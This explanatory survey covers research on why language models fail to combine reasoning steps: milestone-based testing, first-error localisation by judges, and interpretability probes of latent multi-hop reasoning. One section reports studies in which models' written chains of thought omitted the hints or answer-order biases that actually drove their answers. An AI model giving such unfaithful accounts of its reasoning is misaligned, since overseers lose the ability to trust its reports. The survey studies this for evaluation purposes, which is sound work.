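| Solved every milestone alone? | Help that led to success | Name of the gap | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
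|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Roadmap | Roadmap | 33 | 25 |
| Yes | Roadmap and answers | Milestone execution | 14 | 6 |
| Yes | None was enough | Composition | 118 | 125 |
| No | Roadmap, with or without answers | Missing milestone | 6 | 9 |
| No | None was enough | Capability | 22 | 46 |

The 354 problems came from a public collection called NuminaMath. The two models solved 161 and 143 of them without help. The other four models were Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B-Base and two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base that Wang and colleagues had trained further.

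The composition gap was the largest of the five categories for every model, covering 33% to 48% of the problems. After Wang and colleagues removed the cases that GPT-5.5 flagged as grading or formatting errors, it still covered 24% to 37%. This category is stricter than a composition failure in an ordinary test of parts and wholes, because the model fails even when it is given the milestone answers.

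### Random, generic and wrong help

A roadmap could help just by making the model write more or work more carefully. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced it with one for a different problem, or with general advice to break the problem into steps and check the work. They also tried the correct roadmap with wrong answers. The table shows how many problems two 8-billion-parameter models solved at least once. The first is the version of Qwen3-8B-Base trained with rewards for milestones. The second is Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, tested on AIME competition problems it had failed in an earlier test.

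| Help | Trained model, 354 problems | Qwen3-8B, 38 AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| Roadmap for another problem | 78 | 5 |
| General advice | 96 | 5 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 119 | 14 |
| Correct roadmap and answers | 140 | 15 |

All six models in the main study did better with the correct roadmap than with either substitute, so the roadmap's content matters. The 2022 prompting studies and Meng and colleagues' study of supplied sub-questions lacked this control.

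The intermediate answers mattered less consistently. Models did almost as well with the correct roadmap and wrong answers as with the roadmap alone, probably because they could often work out the right values themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved slightly fewer problems with the roadmap and correct answers (163) than with only the roadmap (169).

With the roadmap, the trained model solved 47 problems it had failed without help, but it failed 20 that it had solved without help. Some of the 47 successes were probably luck, and eight more attempts without help would also have solved a few of those problems.

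### Models that change places and training runs that look alike

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best on single attempts without help, with 28.4% correct compared with 25.7% for gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b solved 60.5% of the problems at least once at some level of help, compared with 51.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Wang and colleagues use this to show that how much a model can gain from help can't be judged from its accuracy without help.

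Most of the reversal arises because gpt-oss-20b's correct attempts were spread across more problems. Without help, DeepSeek got more attempts right, but gpt-oss-20b solved 45.5% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 40.4% for DeepSeek. Help widened gpt-oss-20b's lead from 5.1 to 8.8 percentage points.

The ranking also depends on the output limit. With 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek came fifth of the six models in the number of problems solved at any level of help. In a sample, more than half of its attempts without help reached the limit before giving an answer. With 16,384 tokens, the limit in the main results, it came second.

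Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B-Base. One run rewarded only correct final answers, and the other also rewarded correct milestones. The first run raised the model's score on 100 hard MATH problems by 20.0 percentage points, and the second raised it by 18.0. The first run also increased the number of OracleLadder problems the model solved without help by 30, and reduced the number for which it needed the milestone answers by 12. For the second run, the increase was 20 and the reduction was 4.

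The researchers present this as evidence that similar gains in accuracy can come from different changes. They don't rank the training methods, because the second run also began with supervised fine-tuning and used half as many attempts during training. The difference may also not be real. Of the problems that only one of the trained models solved without help, the first model solved 22 and the second solved 12, a split that chance could plausibly produce.

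Results also varied a lot within a training run. The model rewarded only for final answers solved 129 problems at some level of help after 150 training steps, and 170 after 180. The two finished models differed by only five problems on this measure, so comparing the training methods would require several runs of each.

### One success in eight

The milestone test is easy to pass. A model that gets a step right 30% of the time fails all eight attempts about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), so it passes about 94% of the time.

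Suppose a problem needs two such steps and their errors are independent. The model passes both milestones 89% of the time, but it gets both steps right in only 9% of single attempts at the whole problem. Even with eight attempts, there is a 47% chance that it never gets both right in the same attempt. An evaluator who compared the milestone test only with unaided attempts could easily mistake two unreliable steps for a failure to combine them.

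Supplying the answers resolves this objection. A model given both the roadmap and the correct answers doesn't have to do either step, so its unreliability on those steps can't explain why it still fails. This is an advantage over testing only the parts and the whole.

### The step that is never tested

It does not answer a second objection, that the milestone test omits the last step. Wang and colleagues leave that step out because showing its answer would essentially give away the solution to the whole problem.

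In the problem about the moving point, the model still has to integrate the velocity to find the position. A model that can't integrate at + v₀ may pass both milestones, receive both answers and still fail. OracleLadder would count that as a composition gap, although the model lacks an ordinary sub-skill. When the evaluator supplies every milestone answer, the problem tests only the last step. A failure then shows that the last step is hard for the model, but not whether the difficulty is in combining results or in something else.

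The last step can also be large. GPT-5.4 later wrote full solutions to 53 of the problems, and these averaged 5.8 steps, some of them checks or warm-ups. The roadmaps the models received for those problems averaged 2.1 milestones.

One remedy would be to test the last operation in a different problem, for example by asking the model to integrate another simple function. If the model reliably succeeds there but fails in the original problem, a composition failure becomes much more likely. Neither Wang and colleagues nor An and colleagues did this.

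### How the 354 problems were chosen

Wang and colleagues began with 2,000 problems, and GPT-5.4 produced valid roadmaps for 1,024 of them. They kept the 731 on which Qwen3-8B-Base failed all eight attempts at the whole problem but solved every tested milestone at least once. They then removed problems with fewer than two milestones, which left 354.

The set therefore contains only problems on which one model had already solved the parts but failed the whole. This nearly guarantees a large composition gap for that model and its two trained versions. A large gap is less certain for the other models, but they too benefit from milestones that an 8-billion-parameter model could solve. The 33% to 48% range describes this set and doesn't estimate how often models fail to combine steps in mathematics generally.

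The comparison between models is more robust. Wang and colleagues repeated the selection within the 354 problems using each of the six models in turn, and the remaining models ranked in a fairly similar order by composition gap each time.

### What the unsolved problems contained

Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that the model trained with milestone rewards had failed at every level of help. They sorted the problems as follows.

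| Main fault | Problems |
|---|---|
| The roadmap omits a necessary step | 50 |
| The reference answer or the checking program is wrong | 26 |
| Genuine composition failure | 18 |
| Problem too hard for the model | 5 |
| A milestone makes no sense on its own | 1 |

The two researchers chose the same category for 67 problems. They resolved disagreements in favour of faults in the data, so the count of 18 includes only problems that both considered genuine composition failures. Even if the true number is somewhat higher, faults in the roadmaps and the grading account for most of these cases.

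The problem about the moving point had a grading fault. Its reference answer was garbled, so the program marked every attempt wrong. When graded against a corrected reference answer, four of the model's eight unaided attempts were right. After the researchers corrected the grading faults in 25 problems, the model solved 19 of them.

Incomplete roadmaps were harder to repair. After the teacher wrote new roadmaps, the model solved 17 of 45 problems. In an earlier repair attempt it solved 44 of 47, but every new roadmap contained a milestone whose answer was the answer to the whole problem. Results from a roadmap with a missing step understate how well a model combines results, while those from a roadmap that includes the final answer overstate it.

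This audit also casts doubt on the corrected figure of 24% to 37%. GPT-5.5 and the researchers both reviewed 74 of the problems. GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of the 20 that the researchers had attributed to grading, and it flagged some that they hadn't. Its review didn't usefully separate incomplete roadmaps from genuine composition failures, so the corrected figure still includes both.

### Looking again at the 18 failures

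The 18 apparent composition failures were also unstable. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model again, it solved 11 of them at least once, including six without any help. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time, so eight failures don't mean it can't solve the problem.

The researchers later wanted to read the full solutions, but that model was no longer available, so they gave the 18 problems, with the roadmaps and all milestone answers, to Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode and to gpt-oss-20b. They graded the results by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 at least once and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Because these are different models, their success doesn't prove that the original model could combine the steps.

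The retest did find more faults in the data. Five of the 18 problems had defective reference answers, which both researchers had missed the first time. On another problem, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer in all eight attempts, but the program read only the last part of a two-part answer.

One of the five also had wrong milestone answers. Qwen3-8B followed them and failed every time, while gpt-oss-20b detected a contradiction in several attempts and reached the right solution in seven of eight. A model that follows its instructions can therefore do worse on such an item than one that checks them.

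One clear composition failure remained. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts when they were posed separately, but when given both answers and asked to solve the whole problem, it got the area wrong all eight times. Given the same information, gpt-oss-20b found the correct area, 19/4, six times. The failure is real in the sense that Qwen3-8B could solve every part tested and the data were sound, but Wang and colleagues again did not test the last step alone. On a second problem, Qwen3-8B succeeded once in eight attempts and gpt-oss-20b succeeded every time.

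### A different teacher gives different labels

Wang and colleagues had a second teacher, a model called Inkling, write new roadmaps for 53 of the problems. On 83% of these problems, gpt-oss-20b's outcome, success or failure, was the same with the new roadmap as with the original. The figure was 87% when the model was also given the intermediate answers. This is fairly good agreement, since two unrelated sets of results with the same success rates would match on about half of the problems.

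The gap classifications were less consistent between teachers. On 39 problems for which Inkling wrote answers that were easier to check, the classifications under the two teachers matched for 22, all of which gpt-oss-20b had solved without help. Twelve problems counted as composition gaps with the original roadmaps, but none did with Inkling's, and 11 of the 12 became capability gaps.

The model still failed those 11 problems at every level of help, and only the milestone test had changed. Inkling's roadmaps had 7.0 tested milestones on average instead of 2.2, and gpt-oss-20b solved 53% of these milestones alone instead of 94%. Since one failed milestone fails the whole test, a long roadmap can cause a composition gap to be classified as a capability gap. When Wang and colleagues required the model to solve only half of the milestones, the classifications matched for 29 of the 39 problems.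 They advise comparing classifications only between roadmaps with similar numbers of steps.

The same thing happened on other mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, failed 33 of 73 problems from MATH and AIME at every level of help. Only one of these failures was a composition gap, because the model had failed at least one milestone on the other 32 problems. The roadmaps had about five milestones each, and this time the researchers had not limited the set to problems whose milestones a model could already solve.

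Wang and colleagues also tried the method on ten programming problems, where the milestones were small functions. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 6.5% of attempts without help, 41.2% with a plan and descriptions of the functions, and 88.8% with the plan and working code for them. With this most detailed help, it solved every problem at least once, which left no composition gaps. Ten problems are too few to say that composition is easier in programming. These roadmaps also had an advantage over those in mathematics, because the researchers accepted a roadmap only if the teacher's complete program passed the tests, so the supplied functions were known to work as part of a full solution.

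## Reading the written steps to find the first error

OracleLadder supplies correct steps and records whether the model reaches the answer. First-error localisation instead looks for the earliest wrong step in a solution the model wrote itself. This is easiest when a program can calculate every correct step, because nobody has to judge the steps.

### A multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, used tasks of this kind. They draw a solution as a computation graph, in which each node is a value with arrows coming from the values used to calculate it. One of their examples is 7 × 49. The school method starts with 7 × 9 = 63, so the solver writes down 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and placing the 3 after it gives 343. A slightly simplified graph of this calculation has nine nodes.

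| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | 63, 28 |
| 2 | 3 (written down), 6 (carried) |
| 3 | 34 |
| 4 | 343 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The graph's depth is its highest layer, which is 4 here. Width is meant to capture how many values the solver must track at once. Dziri and colleagues base it on the most common shortest distance from an input, and three values share that distance in this graph. Their average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 9 / 4 = 2.25.

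The graph lets readers sort errors by origin. Suppose a model multiplying 49 by 7 writes 7 × 9 = 72. This is a local error, because the inputs are right and the calculation is wrong. The model then writes down 2 and carries 7. Both are propagation errors, meaning correct operations on a wrong value. If it then adds 28 and 7 and gets 34, it has made a restoration error, because the wrong sum gives the right value. It could then join 34 and 2 as "343" and finish with the right answer. The categories don't cover a wrong calculation on a wrong input that gives another wrong value, such as 28 + 7 = 36.

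### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 got wrong

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and ChatGPT solved 55%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems. It also fell sharply on logic puzzles about which person lives in which house, and on a task that involved picking non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest sum.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became nearly perfect at the problem sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, whether it had learned from answers alone or from written steps. Two much longer training runs, which together cost $90,000, didn't change this.

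The researchers sorted the values in the models' written solutions and found that nearly all were correct in the first layers, but the share of correct values dropped towards zero in deeper ones. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. The researchers conclude that the models could perform single steps but couldn't plan and combine them. The counts don't really support this, because one local error can cause several propagation errors. In the graph for 7 × 49, a single mistake at 63 makes the four values that depend on it wrong, so even a model that used its earlier results perfectly would show four propagation errors for one local error.

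The evidence that the models relied on familiar patterns is stronger. When fine-tuned GPT-3 solved a test problem, the partial calculations it needed had appeared in the training data more often than when it failed. The models also learned shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written steps with at least one error.

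### The argument that errors accumulate

Dziri and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and let c be the highest chance that a wrong value turns back into the right one at the next step. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers solutions that were right and stay right, and the second covers those that were wrong and recover. As n grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, accuracy on very long tasks can't stay above about 9%. This version is more general than the horizon formula, which leaves out recovery.

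The conclusion that long tasks must fail depends on c being much smaller than ε. The researchers consider this reasonable because a wrong number rarely leads to the right one by chance. But a model that rereads and corrects its work doesn't depend on chance. If c is 10% and ε is still 1%, the limit rises to 91%. A lower ε also delays the decline, possibly beyond the length of any task that matters in practice.

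Later models changed both numbers. In 2025, GPT-5 could look up and add more than 2,000 numbers in one turn, and reasoning models often go back to check earlier steps. *Faith and Fate* suggested that transformers, the type of network behind these models, could be inherently limited on such tasks, but this now seems to describe models that made frequent errors and seldom corrected them. The paper applied the suggestion only to transformers used "out-of-the-box" and recommended adding planning and refinement. Its finding about problem sizes not seen in training has held up better. In *Composition Collapse*, too, training reduced failures much less at depths the model had not practised.

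### Replaying a search

A more recent experiment uses known steps and also tests whether an error mattered. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to write out a search. The model starts with some resources and a list of exchanges, and must find a sequence of exchanges that produces a target. After each exchange, it must mark the resulting set of resources as new or a repeat. For instance, it might be able to turn C and D directly into G, or turn D into E and then C and E into G. Both routes leave only G, so the model must mark that set as a repeat the second time it gets there.

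A program replayed 24,000 responses from different stages of training and found 5,318 first errors. About 92% occurred where the model had to register a new set or recognise an old one. In 68% of all first errors, the model applied the right exchange and its only mistake was confusing a new set with a repeated one. Steps that required registering or recognising a set were very frequent, and the model made errors on only 0.3% of them. By the end of training, the 14-billion-parameter model had reached 99% accuracy on whole searches, although the test problems were the same kind as those in training.

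Li and colleagues took 767 of the new-or-repeat errors and restarted the model just before each one. The model completed 16.5% of the searches without help, 45.4% when they corrected the one wrong step, and 44.5% when they told it only whether the set was new or a repeat. Both kinds of help were oracle help, given exactly where the model had failed. The unassisted restarts serve as a baseline, because a second attempt at the same step sometimes succeeds by luck. Compared with that baseline, the first error still explains a large part of the failures. The searches that failed even after the correction must have gone wrong again later.

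### Scoring the search for a first error

In most problems no program can list the correct steps, so a person or another model has to judge each step. ProcessBench is a standard test of such judges on mathematical solutions. People marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. A judge gets two scores, the share of correct solutions it accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it identifies the first wrong step. The benchmark combines these into their harmonic mean, or F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A judge that accepts every solution gets 100% on the first score and 0% on the second, so its F1 is zero.

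The first wrong step in a solution can look correct until you read a later one. Suppose a solution to the egg problem subtracts the 3 eggs Janet eats from her 16 and gets 13. That is correct if 13 means the eggs left after breakfast. The next step multiplies 13 by $2, which shows that the solution left out the eggs used for muffins. One reader might place the error at the 13 and another at the multiplication.

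*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure called PRO for this problem. A model checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it properly supports the next one. Where the two checks disagree, the model examines that part in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five possible sources of the inconsistency, rewrites each one, and tests whether this removes it. For ProcessBench, the researchers used 400 solutions to GSM8K problems. The table compares PRO with a method that checks steps only against what came before. F1 is calculated from the published accuracies.

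| Model acting as judge | Forward checks only | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1 | 80.1 |

The gain on short school problems is around one point at most, so the visible error and the original one seem to coincide there most of the time. On sums arranged in a triangle, where the researchers could lengthen the chain of dependent steps, PRO was slightly behind at the smallest size but led by 56.5 to 46.6 at the largest. In medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B as judge, PRO raised the share of planted errors located from 27.6% to 40.0%, but the share of sound solutions accepted fell from 81.8% to 71.1%. A judge that flags early steps more readily will also flag more correct steps, and all four judges showed this trade-off.

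### How far to trust the judges

Strong models now do well on ProcessBench when they have a worked solution to compare against. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge with such solutions. It located the first error at the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and within one step in 94, and it accepted 97 of 100 sound solutions. Theron also checked 30 of the study's own solutions by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 28.

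Judges agree less often without an answer key of marked steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three models from 2025 each looked for the first error in wrong solutions to mathematics, science and common-sense questions. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases and were within one step of each other in 74%. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any of them had named, which shifts the estimated origin of the error towards the start of the solution.

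Some kinds of error are also much harder to find than others. In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on 130 long chains of thought into which GPT-5.4 had inserted errors. The judges' overall F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) ranged from 66.3 to 82.3. These scores hide the differences between kinds of error, which are visible in the shares of inserted errors that the best and worst judges found.

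| Type of inserted error | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Needless repetition | 88.3% | 84.5% |
| Arithmetic or notation | 86.0% | 41.9% |
| Wrong fact | 66.7% | 38.1% |
| Faulty logic | 48.2% | 25.9% |

Every judge missed more than half of the logical errors. If a solution contains a bad inference and an arithmetic slip two steps later, such a judge will often report the slip as the first error. A study that relies on the judge would overcount arithmetic failures and undercount logical ones.

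People also have trouble, and how much depends on the solution's layout. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants short solutions by GPT-5, some with an inserted error. Participants found the wrong step in 95.5% of faulty solutions written as a plain chain of thought, but in 57.1% of those that began with a plan. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions with a plan, compared with 7.7% of the plain ones. The format with a plan was still the most popular. Each participant searched for errors in only one problem, so the percentages are based on few judgements, and the formats also differed in wording and length.

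### Right answers after a wrong step

Theron asked four models from 2024, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, to solve math problems and rate their confidence after each step. He kept problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others. Of 3,873 solutions, 231 reached the right answer after a step that Claude judged wrong. These made up 11% of all right answers, and the share ranged from about 5% for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 to 16% for Llama-3.1-8B.

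Some of these 231 solutions were probably sound. If Claude rejects 3% of sound solutions, as it did on ProcessBench, about 56 of the 231 would be false alarms. The hand check doesn't show how many were, because it covered only solutions with wrong answers. In the rest, the model may have corrected its mistake later, or the mistake may never have affected the answer.

The models' confidence ratings did not help locate the errors. At the first wrong step, their average rating for the solution so far was still between 95% and 99.9%. Theron then cut solutions off after the first wrong step and let the models continue. In one version, he added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

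| Model | Continued without comment | Told that the step had an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 43.0% |

Dziri and colleagues' assumption that recovery is rare therefore fits these small models fairly well, at least when nothing alerts them to the mistake. Phi-4 could often repair its errors but hardly ever did so unprompted. Mistaken warnings also hurt performance. When Theron inserted a confidence rating of 10% instead of 95% after a sound step, Llama's success rate dropped from 81.8% to 68.8%.

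Samanta and colleagues found a similar benefit from knowing where the first error is. Models that restarted from a point before the first error reached the right answer two to four times as often as models that restarted after it. Part of the difference may be because an earlier restart also lets the model redo more of the solution.

### Errors in search and tool use

When a system looks up information, an evaluator can first check whether it found what it needed. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, did this with eleven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. For each fact, they checked whether any retrieved passage mentioned the relevant substance or relationship. If none did, the search had failed. If the retrieved text contained the right answer but the model gave a different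 one, they called the error a composition failure. This is a looser use of the term, because nobody has tested whether the model could answer each part separately.

In one condition, the researchers skipped the search and gave the models every necessary passage, about 750 tokens for the longest questions. Average accuracy was 69.1%, so the models still got almost a third of the questions wrong, and a failure to find information can't explain those errors.

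Much of the difficulty came from how the models had to answer. GPT-4o averaged ten tokens of output in this condition and scored 56.3%. With the same passages and an instruction to reason step by step, it scored 78.1%. It scored 82.0% when it searched for the passages itself, one query at a time, and wrote a partial answer after each search. Writing out its reasoning therefore eliminated about half of its failures with full evidence. Many failures in *Composition Collapse* also disappeared when the models could reason before answering.

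Tallying where first errors occur in agents' work can mislead in a different way. *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, by Bansal and Balaji (2026), collects 558 records of models working on scientific tasks, often with tools such as web search or a Python interpreter. In 68.1% of the records with an error, the first error came at the first step. Bansal and Balaji suggest that monitoring the first tool calls could prevent most failures.

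But half of the records from the three strongest models had at most two steps, so the first step was often one of only two places where an error could occur. The right comparison divides the errors at each position by the number of responses that reached that position without an earlier error, as Li and colleagues did in their replay.

Bansal and Balaji's software recorded an error when a tool call failed or when the model wrote a phrase such as "let me correct". It therefore counted failed calls even when the model tried again, but missed false conclusions that the model reached without either sign. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 failed steps per task and GPT-5.4 only 0.08, yet a model acting as judge rated 83.9% of Claude's tasks and 88.6% of GPT-5.4's as successful. Most of the recorded errors evidently did little harm, and preventing them would not prevent most failures.

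### Written steps that may not have produced the answer

All of this assumes that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought faithful. But a model can settle on an answer for some other reason and write steps that lead to it, in which case the first error in the text is not where the reasoning went wrong.

A model's written steps can leave out what caused its answer. In the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the chosen option. A reader looking for the first error would have found a faulty argument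 in the text, but the order of the options in the examples had caused the mistake.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The final answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others. Larger models tended to depend less on their written steps, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without them. Some multiplications in *Faith and Fate* ended correctly despite written errors, which also suggests that a model's answer doesn't always depend on the steps it writes.

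Reasoning models' written steps can also omit what determined their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into prompts. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested often answered correctly even after planted errors had led their thinking to a wrong result. Without planted errors, their thinking and answers usually agreed, but agreement alone doesn't prove that the thinking produced the answers.

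### When a written error is informative anyway

A written error can affect later steps even if the text is not a full record of the model's computation, because the model uses its earlier text as input when it continues. If it writes 72 for 7 × 9 and then carries a 7, the wrong product has affected the next step, whatever led the model to write it. This effect is most plausible when a task has too many intermediate values for the model to track without writing them down, as in a search that must keep track of every set of resources already reached. It is least plausible on short questions that the model can answer directly.

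An evaluator can test for dependence by correcting the step, letting the model continue, and comparing the results with fresh continuations from the same point without the correction. A clear rise in success is good evidence that the step mattered. Li and colleagues used this test on Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GPT-6 Astra finding the errors and writing the corrections. On GPQA-Diamond, correction raised Qwen's success rate from 17% to 41% across 41 cases. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the rate went from 5.2% to 5.9% across 272 cases. The absence of a clear rise shows very little about whether the errors mattered, because a model that lacks the ability to finish the problem will fail with or without the correction.

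The test can't detect the influence of a hint or an option order that never appears in the written steps, because there is nothing there to correct. A correction may also supply more than the missing step, such as part of the plan, and the test can't separate the two effects. Li and colleagues left out corrections that gave away the answer. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed a sample of 48 of the located errors and confirmed 87.5% of them, but accepted only 78.6% of the corrections.

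An error can also cause one solution to fail without reflecting a lasting weakness in the model. For each of the 3,197 errors that GPT-6 Astra located, Li and colleagues wrote a short question that tested only the operation at that step, and they asked the model that had made the error four times. The model failed at least half of the attempts for only 15.6% of the errors, which we can call recurring. In the other cases, it could usually do the step separately, so it had either slipped or had trouble with the step in the context of the longer problem. Correcting a recurring error raised success by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the other errors. Since both kinds of correction helped, an improvement alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the sub-skill, and the separate question is needed to test that.

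## Looking inside the model when it writes no steps

When a model answers a two-step question directly, it leaves no written step to check or correct. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", the model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar, who killed Simba's father. If it answers each step correctly as a separate question but gets the combined question wrong, those answers don't show whether it failed to identify Simba or identified him but failed at the second step.

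When a model writes no steps, some researchers examine the numbers it calculates between reading the question and answering it. They need access to the model's internals, so they use open models, usually small ones.

### Layers, readings and replacements

A language model passes text through a fixed stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer updates. Within a layer, the attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the MLP, then processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has its own parameters, so one layer may be able to retrieve a fact that another can't. A model that answers without writing steps has to complete both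 reasoning steps by the last layer.

The simplest way to read an intermediate answer is the logit lens. If h is the hidden state after some layer, and W is the matrix the model uses after its last layer to score possible tokens, the logit lens calculates

scores = W × norm(h),

where norm rescales the numbers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* compares this to asking which token the model would produce if the later layers contributed nothing. If "Simba" scores highly at layer 15 and "Scar" at layer 25, the model seems to have taken the steps in order.

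Another method, Patchscopes, copies the hidden state into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder's hidden state, and the model continues the text. If the model writes, for example, that Simba is a lion, the copied state contained enough information to name Simba.

Even if "Simba" can be read from the hidden state, the model may not use it to produce the answer. To test that, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. In patching, they copy values from one run of the model into another. Suppose they copy a hidden state from the same question about *Hamlet* into the run about *The Lion King*, and the answer changes from Scar to Claudius. The copied values affect the answer, but they might have carried the answer "Claudius" rather than the character "Hamlet".

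### Whether models take both steps

A model could answer the Lion King question without using Simba, because plot summaries mention the film, the killing and Scar together. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that it combined two facts.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested first whether an indirect description, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'", made a model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and second whether stronger recall made it use more of what it knew about him. They found substantial evidence for the first step, which improved with model size, and moderate evidence for the second, which showed no clear improvement. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps.

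In 2025, the same five researchers published a stricter test. They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. When the intermediate answer was a country, the best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew. When it was a year, as in the Johansson question, they combined only about 5%. An average over both types would hide this difference, and the gap a benchmark measures can depend heavily on which facts it uses.

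### A first answer that comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) propose that models sometimes finish the first step so late that the facts for the second step are no longer available in the remaining layers. They built 82,020 two-step questions and removed those a model could still answer with the starting point or the first relation deleted. They then compared questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

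Using Patchscopes, they usually found the intermediate answer in the early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the final answer in later layers, at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. In the Lion King example, Simba would appear three layers late, and the remaining layers might not be able to retrieve the name of his father's killer.

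The delay is much less clear in the other models. In three of them, the intermediate answer appeared 0.2 to 2.1 layers later in failures than in successes, and in two it appeared slightly earlier. These averages exclude the many questions on which Patchscopes never found the intermediate answer.

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation by back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue from there. This lets the model use its early layers again with Simba already in the hidden state. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

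These percentages are based on a lenient standard, because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and the researchers needed the right answer to know which had succeeded. It is hard to say how many rescues happened by chance without comparing them with the effects of hundreds of random changes to the hidden state. Biran and colleagues accept that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

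Two of their other results suggest that a late first step is only part of the problem. In the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last token, where the second step happens, than at the end of the first step. Patchscopes also decoded the correct final answer from the last token in 33% to 65% of the failures. In some of these cases the model may have completed both steps and then lost the answer. But Patchscopes runs the hidden state through further layers, and those layers could have done some of the missing computation.

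Models trained on invented facts provide better evidence that later layers can lack a needed ability. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model on single facts and some two-step combinations. The model stayed near chance on questions whose second step needed a fact that had never served as a second step in training. It had formed the right intermediate answer by layer 5, but for such facts the upper layers had only learned to output an answer that was already present. When the researchers made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, so that the model effectively ran the same layers twice, it could solve these questions too. This is similar to back-patching but doesn't require choosing layers for each question.

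A similar problem can occur when models answer questions about a person or thing shown in an image. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that three LLaVA models failed to use the early layers in which their underlying language models recall facts about a name in text. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a similar pathway for names and images, so the problem doesn't affect every model that reads images.

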